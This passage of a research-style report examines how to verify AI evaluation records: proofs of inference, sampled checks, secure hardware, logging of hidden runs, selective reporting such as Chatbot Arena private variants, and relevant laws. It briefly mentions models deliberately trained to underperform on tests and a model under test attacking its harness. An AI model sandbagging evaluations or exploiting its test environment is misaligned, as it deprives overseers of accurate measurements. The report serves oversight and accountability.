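which takes only 3n². For n = 1,000, that is three million multiplications in place of a billion. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime p and C is wrong, the two sides agree with a probability of at most 1/p. Proof systems for whole models apply more elaborate random checks to every layer. They combine these with commitments, so that the checker never has to handle the weights.

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, the fastest published system for proving inference on a very large model. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents it as the work of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team with partners that include EPFL and MIT. The developer first commits to the weights and then produces a proof for each request. The commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers around 16 million requests. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system from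 the same month with different strengths. The table combines Solberg's figures with the figures for FlashProve in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion in use for each token | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters, all in use |
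| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens a second | About 44 tokens a second |
| GPU time, compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Proof size | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 threads | 19 seconds on one core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two overheads have different baselines. Anthropic compared its prover with a standard, highly optimised server, while Solberg used Sable's own engine as the baseline. FlashProve reaches its top speed only when it handles 24 requests at a time. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports 17.41 tokens a second for a single request. Both systems are still much faster than zkLLM, a 2024 system that needed up to 15 minutes for one reply from a model with 13 billion parameters. Such proofs remain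 slow without a GPU. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured 57.1 tokens a minute on 24 processor threads, for a model with only 0.27 billion parameters.

Sable is unsuitable for most commercial models because each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to expose them. If each of the 1,024 attempts contained 20 replies, proving every reply would take 20,480 proofs.

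Both systems prove calculations with whole numbers, so they replace the original model with an integer version. On ordinary text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B and the original agree on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version of Maverick disagrees with the original at 6.8% or 9.4% of positions, depending on the text. These differences may have little effect on scores. On two other models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, Sable's integer versions scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on a general-knowledge test and within 1.7 points on school mathematics. But a developer that ran the test on its ordinary servers generally can't produce an exact proof for those transcripts later, because the integer version would have produced different text. To get an exact proof, it has to run the test on the integer version from the start.

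Proofs also differ in how much of a reply they cover. By default, FlashProve proves a single token, the most likely one after a given text. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. This mode doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes. Sable covers the whole reply, including the sampling and where the model stopped.

One token is enough to answer a multiple-choice question. For 1,024 questions of up to 1,024 tokens each, FlashProve would need 43 batches of about 224 seconds, or 2.7 hours on one GPU. The proofs would total 19 GB. An auditor with 24 threads could check them all in about 15 minutes by checking one proof on each thread at a time, if the threads did not slow each other down.

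The software may still contain errors. Anthropic's team proved the protocol's security in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and released a slower checking program that has been proved correct in Lean. However, Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the code that runs match exactly. An auditor relying on a FlashProve proof in a dispute should therefore run both checking programs.

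### Cheaper proofs that check a sample

Much of the cost comes from proving every step. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, published a cheaper method in March 2026 that checks only a few. The developer puts every internal value from the run into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. A checker then picks a random value aⱼ in the model's last layer and asks the developer to open it, along with the values aᵢ that feed into it and the weights wᵢⱼ that connect them. The checker tests whether

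aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢ)

where φ is a fixed function that the model applies to each sum. Next, the checker picks one of the aᵢ at random and repeats the test, layer by layer, until it reaches the prompt. Anchuri and colleagues first considered testing isolated values, but found that the differences between two models typically show up only in the later layers. An isolated test in an early layer would probably pass, whereas a path always crosses the later ones.

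Anchuri and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B, among other models. They report that it cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds compared with full cryptographic proofs, although its proofs are moderately larger. Its guarantees are also weaker. The method is good at detecting a developer who ran a substantially different model, and it caught every forgery the team attempted. But if a developer runs the right language model and tampers with its output, the chance of detection can be very low, and Anchuri and colleagues leave this as an open problem. The opened values also reveal parts of the weights. An auditor could use the method to find out whether a weaker model had answered a large share of the 1,024 attempts, but not to confirm that one suspicious reply was genuine.

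*Seal, Then Sample* applies full proofs to randomly chosen parts of the calculation. In a run with Llama-2-70B, it divided one inference into 163 chunks and proved five of them. If half the chunks were false, five random ones would include at least one false chunk 97% of the time. If only one were false, the chance would be about 3%. Proving took 21 minutes, but the whole inference took 13.9 hours, mostly to run the integer version of the model in the prototype.

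Song's system works with the output of ordinary floating-point servers. It checks randomly chosen blocks of the calculation, with a margin for rounding error in each. The developer can retry in secret until the sample misses every false block, so Song assumes up to 2⁶⁴ tries and requires the overall chance of success to stay below 2⁻⁴⁰. If half of the computation is false, 105 random blocks are all sound with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so the chance of success over 2⁶⁴ tries is at most 2⁻⁴¹. The system draws 105 blocks from each of three groups, or 315 in total.

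With those default settings, a developer could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass the check. That may be acceptable to a customer worried that a provider will substitute a cheaper model, but in an evaluation, changing a single token can turn a failure into a pass. Lowering the threshold to 10% takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times the work. Song has timed such proofs mainly on small models. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, in a mode that uses fewer samples, took 450 seconds of GPU time.

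### Frontier-size models and long agent runs

Participants in the May 2026 AViD workshop did not consider many of these methods ready for use at scale. According to the workshop's summary, TEEs could already show that the expected model had loaded, but they gave limited protection against skilled physical attacks and were typically unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights occupy several terabytes. The open problem for recomputation was getting the same tokens twice, and Rinberg presented a prototype that handles variation between runs. Zero-knowledge proofs had become much faster within two years, and real-time proofs for frontier models seemed increasingly plausible in the coming years.

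FlashProve, which appeared less than six months later, produces proofs for a model with 400 billion parameters, but a batch takes nearly four minutes, so it doesn't work in real time. The double-blind pilot was also new, but it used a small Gemini model, so it doesn't show that a TEE can hold the largest ones.

| | Recomputation | TEE | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a reader must trust | The auditor and the auditor's machine | The hardware maker and the measured software | The proof system and the checking program |
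| Who sees the weights | The auditor's machine | The TEE | Only the developer |
| Extra computing | A fraction of the original run | About five times with a GPU, by one estimate | Roughly 40 to 95 times |
| Usable on existing transcripts | Yes, if the developer saved the seeds and settings | No | Only by a looser standard |

Full proofs are practical for short questions and answers, but not yet for long agent runs. If each of the 1,024 attempts grew to 200,000 tokens, it would far exceed both the 16,384 tokens that Sable has handled and FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens. Cutting the transcript into shorter pieces wouldn't help, because the model's later replies depend on everything that came before.

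Recomputation scales better with length. To check 44 random replies, the auditor's model processes at most 200,000 tokens per reply, or 8.8 million in total, which is about 4% of the text in the whole test. The auditor can reduce this further by choosing several replies from the same attempt, but the sample then covers fewer attempts.

A TEE is the only one of the three that can also verify the harness and the tools, if they run inside it. But each added program gives an attacker more to exploit, and the attacker may be the model under test. The model's commands should therefore run in a separate TEE from the one that writes the log. If the test uses live websites, the attestation can show what content the harness received but not whether that content was genuine.

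The methods also work together. For the 256-task test, the developer could run the model on its normal servers and record the seeds, software versions and batch sizes. An auditor could then recompute a random sample of the replies inside a TEE, without seeing the weights. The TEE is slow and costly, but it would handle only a few per cent of the text. The developer could not tell in advance which replies the auditor would check.

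## Runs that were never recorded or never disclosed

Even if an auditor has recomputed a sample of replies and confirmed that the committed model generated them, the developer may have run the whole test nine other times without disclosing the results. Hashes, timestamps and attestations can only be checked for runs that somebody has put forward, so they can't reveal the other nine.

### Two histories with the same log

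If a run leaves no entry, the log, its root and its anchor are exactly what they would be if the run had never happened. Zhao and colleagues turn this observation into a proof about the actions of deployed agents, and the proof carries over to test runs. Suppose the developer claims that every run of the 256-task test in March scored below 20%. Two histories are possible:

- In history A, the developer runs the test twice, scores 17% and 18%, and logs both runs.
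- In history B, the developer does the same, then switches logging off and runs the test a third time. The model scores 24%.

The claim is true in history A and false in history B, but the log has the same two entries in both, so a method of checking the claim against the log must return the same verdict in both. A method is sound if it never supports a false claim or contradicts a true one. "Supported" would be wrong in B and "contradicted" would be wrong in A, so a sound method must return "undecidable". This argument does not depend on computing power, so a stronger hash function would not help.

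The proof assumes that the developer writes its own records and may sign them, and that it may leave out a run but never invents one. It also assumes that independent writers, such as a server run by another organisation, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the developer can't alter or forge their records. Real developers could also invent entries, but the log can't support the claim even if they never do. Signatures, hash chains and outside copies of the log's hash don't change this, because they cover only the entries that the developer submitted.

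As with false entries, the claim is much easier to refute than to support, because one authentic record of the 24% run is enough to refute it. To support it, a checker needs independent records that would have shown any run scoring 20% or more. Zhao and colleagues call this coverage. They present it only as a necessary condition, because an independent record is of little use if a run can bypass it. Some refutations also need complete records. For example, to show that the developer ran a test without registering it, an auditor needs evidence of the run and a register known to have no gaps.

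### Unlogged, unanchored and unopened runs

A hidden run may leave more or less evidence behind, depending on how far the developer took it through the normal process.

| What the developer did | What still exists | How the run could come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Never logged it | Traces in other systems, such as the model server's request log | Someone examines those systems, or a person who knows about the run reports it |
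| Logged it privately but never anchored the log | A log that the developer can delete or rewrite | A legal demand or a leak, if the log still exists |
| Sealed the result in a timestamped commitment but never opened it | A value that fixes the result and its date | Anyone with the data and the salt can open it |

Sealed results look the most trustworthy, and a developer can exploit this by running the test ten times, timestamping a commitment to each result, and opening only the lowest. The opened result has a genuine token and true transcripts written by the right model. A reader cannot count the other nine because a timestamp authority's tokens don't name the requester and OpenTimestamps mixes each hash with those of other users. Similarly, a developer that wanted to seem good at forecasting could seal 101 forecasts, from 0% to 100%, and later open the correct one.

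A developer who commits to several results can't change them later but can still choose which to disclose. Preventing this requires a public count of the commitments and a rule for what happens to any left unopened.

### What a developer gains by choosing

The gain depends on how much scores vary between identical runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this on 500 programming tasks, running each of twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times. The highest and lowest scores for each combination were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart, and the standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points.

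With 256 tasks instead of 500, random variation would be about 1.4 times as large, giving standard deviations of 1.0 to 2.5 points. Two points is therefore a reasonable assumption for a run with one attempt per task. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of ten runs will on average be 1.54 standard deviations (3.1 points) below the mean, according to the table *Expected values of normal order statistics*.

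Suppose a developer has to add costly safeguards if its model scores 20% or more, and the model's true average is 22%.

| Runs | Average distance of the lowest score below the mean | Chance that at least one run scores below 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | 1.1 points | 29% |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 58% |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 82% |
| 20 | 3.7 points | 97% |

Reporting only the lowest of ten runs turns a result that would probably trigger the safeguards into one that probably won't. This works only when the true average is near the threshold. If the true average were 25%, at least one of ten runs would score below 20% only about 6% of the time. Making four attempts at each task in every run would also limit the effect, because it would halve the standard deviation and leave the lowest of ten runs about 1.5 points below the mean.

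A developer gains far more by choosing which attempt to keep for each task. DeepSWE-preview, one of the models in the experiment, solved 34.4% of tasks on average with one of the harnesses, but would solve only 15.5% on every one of five attempts. A developer that made five attempts at each task and kept the worst would therefore report 15.5%, a drop of 19 points. It could claim that the discarded attempts had crashed. Results on single tasks often vary this much between runs. In *AgentLens* (2026), a test of programming agents, 16 of 32 test cases passed in some of five identical runs and failed in others, although the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, one model scored 0.80 on a task in one run and 0.10 in another.

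The developer can also try different settings and report the most convenient ones. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested language models for anchoring, the tendency to let an arbitrary number influence a later estimate. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices, the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have picked combinations to support almost any conclusion, even one that seemed to hold across several models.

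### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI testing concerns Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena. Visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks models by these votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies could test several unreleased versions of a model there and make only one score public. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the months before its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. Meta's total was 43 when they included the site's separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

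The site's operator, LMArena, disputed much of the study. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that LMArena's policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and maintains that any company could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. The reply lists several factual errors, but the count of 27 is not among them, and the abstract of the NeurIPS version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* still gives that number.

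The size of the advantage is less certain. Singh and colleagues simulated how much testing many versions raises the best score, but their study reports the gain inconsistently. A summary gives about 100 points for ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20 versions. LMArena objected that the result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions differ. Its own simulation showed a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and the gain disappeared as new votes came in.

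Part of the disagreement is about what should count as an unfair gain. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes picking a version that is really better from picking one that was lucky, and treats the first as fair. Singh and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the site, in which two identical copies of a model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance can explain the gap. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

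LMArena first replied that it published a score only for the model a company released. Willison objected that a company could still submit dozens of versions, release the one with the highest score and leave the other scores unpublished. In Meta's case, the listed version also differed from the one people could download. LMArena said, in a statement that Willison (2025) preserved, that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the listed model to appeal to human voters. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that Meta had used different models for different benchmarks.

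Arena's policy, updated on 30 April 2026, still allows companies to test several unreleased versions anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw a version before its test is complete. If a company releases one of these versions, Arena marks the version's score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. Fresh votes remove the effect of luck, but readers don't learn how many versions the company tried.

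None of these tests measured a dangerous skill, and the companies wanted high scores. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They mention the Arena findings and warn that similar problems might arise with safety tests. In that case, the developer would use the same method but keep the lowest score.

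### Registering runs in advance

A developer that announces a test before running it can't drop a bad result without anyone noticing. For the 256-task test, it would publish the number of runs, the attempts and tokens allowed per task, the rule for handling crashes, and how it will combine the scores. It should also state which result will trigger the safeguards. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends fixing such decision criteria, along with the types of harm and the sampling plan, before anyone decides whether to release the model.

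Medical researchers have registered trials for decades. ClinicalTrials.gov, a US register, opened in 2000 and now has over half a million entries. Psychologists and other social scientists adopted registration later, and Vaccaro cites early evidence that their registered studies have smaller effects and more often have null results. Less selective reporting could explain this, though researchers who choose to register may also be more careful in other ways. AI conferences and journals did not require registration as of October 2025, according to *Reproducibility* (2025). Reuel and colleagues do ask in their reporting form whether a publicly verifiable or timestamped plan existed before the evaluation was built.

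The comparison with medicine doesn't hold for cost. A drug company can't easily run a secret trial first, because it has to recruit patients and doctors. Vaccaro notes that another trial with an AI agent may take only seconds and cost pennies, and that abandoned versions leave no trace in the published paper. A developer could therefore run the 256-task test ten times, choose the settings that gave the lowest score, and register those. In the template, Vaccaro asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, but readers have to trust the answer.

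Tasks generated from a randomness beacon after registration partly close this gap, because a score that was low by chance will tend to rise toward the average on new tasks. However, a system prompt that makes the model give up early will lower the new score too.

The developer must also be unable to register ten plans and report one. It can do this by using a single public log, named in advance, that gives every run a number before the first attempt:

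1. The harness adds a start entry with the next number and the hash of the manifest.
2. An independent witness signs the log's new root.
3. The developer runs the test and adds a commitment to the result under the same number.
4. Before any result counts, the developer opens all of them, including those from runs that crashed.

If the log has ten start entries and the developer opens one result, readers know that nine are missing. They can reject the score, or allow that it may be the lowest of ten and so about 3 points too low. Runs should be logged when they start because a developer that logged only finished runs could stop any run that was going badly for it and leave no record. The same rule should apply to single attempts at a task, since choosing among attempts task by task changes the score much more than choosing among whole runs.

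Numbering shows when results from a registered run have not been anchored or opened. It can't reveal a run that the developer started on another copy of the harness that wasn't connected to the log.

### Comparing the log with other records

A secret run still uses processors and still has to send requests to the model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe compute accounting, which would let countries check that nobody is secretly training a large model. A data centre's operator declares all its work, and inspectors check the declarations, partly by repeating some of the work. The inspectors then compare the total declared computing with what the chips could have done. If little capacity is unaccounted for, there was not enough left for a forbidden training run.

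Evaluation runs are too small for this method to detect. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run declared at 10²⁵ operations that actually used 1.5 × 10²⁵, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. If each of the 1,024 attempts uses 200,000 tokens and the model uses 100 billion of its parameters for each token, the whole test takes roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, at about two operations per parameter. The extra 5 × 10²⁴ operations in the training run would be enough for about 120,000 such tests.

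Access records are more useful because they show what the chips were doing. An auditor can search the model server's request log for the text of the 256 tasks, then check that every match appears in the evaluation log and that every logged evaluation has matching requests. Requests without a transcript point to an undisclosed run. As with transcripts, this works best against a team or an employee who can edit only one of the logs. Someone could also avoid a match by rewording the tasks or running a copy of the model on a separate machine.

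Other companies sometimes have better evidence. If the test uses another company's model to grade the transcripts, that company can count the grading requests. One run should produce about 1,024 requests, so a count near 10,000 would need an explanation. The developer can avoid leaving this evidence by grading the secret runs with its own model.

A mismatch between two records doesn't by itself show what caused it. In Zhao and colleagues' constructed email example, the agent's signed log contains three emails, but the mail server recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person may have used the account. They call that email "undecidable" until another record shows who sent it. Unexplained requests to a model are also ambiguous, since an engineer might have been debugging a single task. The developer should therefore give each registered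 run its own account on the model server, so that every request either belongs to a numbered run or needs an explanation.

### Letting an outside party run the test

An outside evaluator knows how many runs it carried out and can publish all of them. Even a single outside run gives the regulator a score that nobody selected from several attempts. If the developer published the lowest of ten scores, the outside run will be 3.1 points higher on average. That difference could be due to chance, so it doesn't prove that the developer hid anything.

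A developer may privately test several versions of a model before the evaluator arrives and submit the one that scored lowest. If it then releases a different version, comparing the hashes of the submitted and released weights will reveal the switch. If it releases the version it submitted, the evaluator's score is a fair measure of the released model. Private practice with the actual tasks is a bigger problem, which double-blind tests address by hiding the tasks from the developer.

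Selection can also happen after the evaluator has finished. A developer could hire three evaluators under contracts that let it block publication, then release only the most favourable report. To prevent this, each evaluator can add an entry to a public log when it accepts a job and another when it delivers the results, even if the details stay confidential. Readers would then know that two reports were missing.

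Scher and Thiergart observed in 2024 that outside evaluations relied almost entirely on trust that developers were not working against the evaluators. For agreements between countries, they suggest that inspectors could watch the developer's staff run the tests. This would give inspectors a reliable account of the runs they attend, but not of runs on other days.

### Weights that work only on logging hardware

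If a model's weights could run only on machines that log every use, a developer could not test the model in secret. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware of this kind, called flexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors all the data going in and out. Opening the enclosure would wipe the secret keys. The second processor could encrypt a model's weights so that only certain other flexHEG devices could decrypt them, and it could issue signed receipts for its chip's work.

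To support a claim that no other runs took place, the receipts would have to account for all the time, including idle time, on every device that ever held the weights. Petrie and colleagues describe this kind of accounting for claims such as "no model above a certain size was trained here". The devices could also prove that the weights had never left a known group of machines.

This would satisfy the coverage condition from the proof only if the model had never existed in unencrypted form outside the hardware, so training would have to take place there too. Scher and Thiergart caution that the chips that decrypt the weights may not be secure enough, and a single extracted copy could be run anywhere without a trace. A developer could also train an imitation of the model on ordinary chips and test that, although its scores would be only a rough guide to the original's.

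Even a complete set of receipts does not show which requests were tests. A model in commercial use may answer millions of requests a day, and 1,024 test attempts look much like customers' programming sessions. The devices would have to compare requests with the test's tasks, or the auditor would need access to the requests, which may contain private data. The problem is easier before release, because only the developer's staff use the model.

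Petrie and colleagues also propose that the hardware could prove that automated tests ran at regular intervals during training. A device could halt training if a test was missing or its result was too high. With a fixed schedule, a developer could not skip a test at an awkward moment or choose which saved version of the model to measure. The developer could still run extra tests between the scheduled ones, and the requirement would apply only to tests that need no human judgement. Changes after training would require further tests.

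Petrie and colleagues describe these mechanisms as rough sketches and are not sure that all of them are practical. They say that making tests reliable when a developer deliberately trains the model to underperform on them is a very difficult open problem. The hardware might be able to prove that no such training took place, but this is hard without revealing how the developer trained the model.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

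People can report runs that left no record in any system an auditor can reach. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective, in part because people can also judge loosely worded promises, which technical methods usually can't. A single employee with the transcripts from the 24% run could disprove a claim of completeness, because one authentic record of an omitted run is enough.

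A disgruntled employee could forge a transcript, so leaked evidence has to be authenticated. If the developer signed and timestamped a commitment to a result, an employee who leaks the data and the salt can show that they match it, and the developer can't plausibly disown them. A developer that commits to ten results and opens one leaves nine commitments that its own staff could use to authenticate leaks. For a run with no commitment, investigators would have to compare the leaked transcript with other evidence, such as server logs or a second witness's account.

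If no employee reports an undisclosed run, that is only weak evidence that there wasn't one. Perhaps only two engineers knew about the run, or the employees feared losing their jobs. Interviewers are more likely to learn about such a run if they question several people separately and ask specific questions, such as how often they ran the test and who decided which result to publish. The answers still can't show that the list of runs is complete.

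### What a complete record shows about effort

Even if the record is accurate and no run is missing, the score may be low because the developer didn't try very hard. A complete record helps outsiders judge this because it shows how many attempts the model had, how many tokens it could use, and which tools and prompts the developer tried. If 300 of the 1,024 attempts reached the token limit while the model was still making progress, the score probably understates its ability. The manifest might also show that the developer left the reasoning effort on a low setting or gave the model no debugger for a programming test.

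The individual results let readers calculate figures that the developer didn't publish. If a model solved a task in c of m attempts, an estimate of its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b items from a. One success in four attempts gives 25% for a single attempt and 50% for two. The difference matters for safety, since an attacker can usually try more than once. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview's score rose from 34.4% with one attempt to 52.9% with five.

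The record also lets readers see how little a few failures prove. If the model failed a task in all four attempts, a reader can be 95% confident only that its success rate on that task is below 53%. It would take 59 failures in a row to bring that limit below 5%. Readers can't calculate these limits if the developer publishes only the overall score.

McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report much of this information, including the version tested, the prompting methods, the number of runs and the results under other conditions. They also ask which safeguards were active. A model that refuses to answer because of a safeguard may score low, then score much higher once someone bypasses it. Their standard covers how clearly a company reports a test, not the quality of the test, so a clear report on a weak test could meet it in full. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* assigns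 independent evaluators the remaining task of assessing whether a test is large and broad enough to justify the developer's conclusion.

Even those evaluators can judge only the methods that someone tried. Two models could produce the same 1,024 transcripts even though, with better tools, one would solve half of the tasks it failed and the other would still fail them all. If the developer never tried those tools, the two records are identical, and a checker can't tell the models apart, just as it couldn't tell history A from history B. Scher and Thiergart list undiscovered techniques for drawing out a model's abilities among the limits of current evaluations. They add that, for sufficiently advanced systems, it may be impossible to prove that testers have drawn out everything a model can do.

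A developer that keeps the weights can at least let others try new methods later. If someone doubles the score in 2028 with a technique that nobody knew in 2026, the original record is still true, and its manifest shows what the earlier testers did differently. If the new technique fails, the failure rules out only that technique.

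## What laws, standards and current practice ask of evaluation records

Nobody can repeat a 2026 test in 2028 if the developer has deleted the files. The laws aimed at developers of the most capable models mostly allow them to do so. Developers must publish summaries of their tests and keep certain documents, but they don't have to keep the transcripts, hash them or have them timestamped. New York had a law that came closer to requiring such records, but replaced it about three months after the governor signed it.

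### The European Union

Developers who sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, requires signatories to keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, and to give it to the AI Office on request. A description could meet this requirement without including any of the 1,024 transcripts from the 256-task test.

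Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each model, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Office can ask for more. However, the developer draws the sample and doesn't have to commit to the full set first, so the Office has to trust that the draw was random. Even a random draw of five would have only an 18% chance of including an altered transcript if 40 of the 1,024 were altered.

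The Code comes closest to an integrity rule in its transparency chapter, where signatories agree to keep their model documentation "protected from unintended alterations". That documentation covers matters such as the model's architecture and training data, while evaluations are described under the safety chapter. Read literally, the rule also covers only accidents, not an engineer who raises a score on purpose. The Code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that it doesn't specify what this means in practice. An evaluator therefore can't be sure of seeing the logs.

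Article 12 of the AI Act, often cited as a rule on AI records, covers high-risk systems in use, such as software that ranks job applicants. These systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and companies must generally keep the logs for at least six months. According to Zhao and colleagues, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Article 12 doesn't require companies to protect the logs against alteration, and it doesn't apply to a developer's tests of a general-purpose model before release.

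Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires the technical documentation for high-risk systems to include test logs and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". The provider must keep this documentation for ten years. But the provider's own staff sign and date the logs and reports, so nobody outside the company confirms the date.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have passed similar laws. Their main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

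California's law came first and has been in force since January 2026. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) refer to building a "robust and transparent evidence environment". The retention rule is modest. A developer that redacts trade secrets or security details from the documents it publishes must keep the unredacted records for five years, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *California SB 53*. This preserves the full text of a published summary, but the rule doesn't stop a developer from deleting transcripts it never included.

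New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025. It required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the procedure, and to keep this information for as long as they deployed the model plus five years. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* called the documentation duty more prescriptive than California's. An amendment signed on 27 March 2026 replaced the entire text. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, has the same five-year rule for redacted information as California's law but does not require developers to keep test records. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

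New York could still restore part of the old duty by regulation. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the state's Department of Financial Services may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. That power might cover a rule requiring developers to publish the root of each test log on the day of the test.

Illinois went further than the other two by requiring outside audits. Under its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks, which are developers' published plans for managing catastrophic risks. The developer must give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials and keep the full audit report for as long as it deploys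 a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

However, the developer may forbid the auditor to copy, keep or remove materials. An auditor who reads 100 transcripts in 2028 may therefore have nothing to compare with the files that a court receives in 2030. Printing the log's 32-byte root in the audit report could solve this. The Act does not require it, and a developer might object under its security rules, although a salted root reveals nothing about the transcripts.

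The state may not see much of the evidence either. The law firm DLA Piper observes in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted audit report. The Act requires machine-readable summaries of risk assessments "to facilitate verification of model claims", but software can only compare these summaries with one another, because only the developer holds the transcripts needed to check them.

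| Text | What the company must keep | For how long | Protection against alteration | Outside timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | A description of evaluations and results | At least 10 years after release | Only for other model documentation, against unintended changes | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems only | Logs of use; test logs and reports | At least 6 months; 10 years | Staff signatures on the test logs and reports | No |
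| California SB 53 | Unredacted versions of published documents | 5 years | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Unredacted versions of published documents | 5 years | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Unredacted versions of published documents; the full audit report | 5 years; while a model is deployed plus 5 years | No | No |

A developer can still commit itself to more than these laws require. All three states can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation of its own published safety framework. If the framework promised an outside timestamp for every test log, skipping one would be a violation. The risk of a fine would make the promise more credible, but it also gives the developer's lawyers a reason to leave it out.

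### Draft standards

Engineers often follow technical standards long before any law requires it, so the 2026 drafts may matter more than the statutes. Zhao and colleagues compared several of them as they stood in September. NIST's draft AI 300-1, on documentation, covers only datasets and models and leaves whole AI systems to future work. The harness, tools and token limits belong to the system, so a developer could follow the draft closely and still omit much of what determines a score. NIST's AI 200-2, on evaluation, warns that benchmarks often measure proxies. Even a perfect record of a test can't settle whether the test measures the right thing.

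A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force on how AI agents get permission to use other systems has the strongest wording: "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident." The capitals mark a requirement for anyone who builds software to that specification, but the draft is unfinished and creates no legal duty.

The draft's seven minimum fields include the action that the agent requested, but Zhao and colleagues note that they omit the arguments that determine the action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. In the programming example, a tamper-evident log with only these fields could show that the model edited a file but not which file or what it wrote, which would make the log nearly useless for deciding whether the model had cheated.

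### What a hash or timestamp is worth in court

Under the EU's eIDAS Regulation of 2014, a court can't reject a timestamp merely because it is electronic. If the timestamp is "qualified", the court also presumes that its date and time are accurate and that the data have not changed since, so anyone who disputes either point has to prove otherwise. Only providers approved by a national authority can issue qualified timestamps, and they must be audited at least every two years.

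Suppose the developer got a qualified timestamp on 1 March for the root of its 1,024 transcripts, and in November a regulator suspects that someone has swapped the files. The court presumes that the date is accurate and the data intact, so the regulator has to produce evidence against one or the other. With an ordinary RFC 3161 token or an OpenTimestamps proof, the developer would have to persuade the court that the method was reliable, perhaps by paying an expert witness, even though the ordinary token may be technically just as good. An opponent could try to rebut the presumption by showing that forgers could already break the provider's signature algorithm.

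Under a 2024 amendment, courts presume that the entries in an electronic ledger run by a qualified provider are intact and in the right order. A developer could use such a service for its test log, but the presumption would cover only the entries the developer chose to submit.

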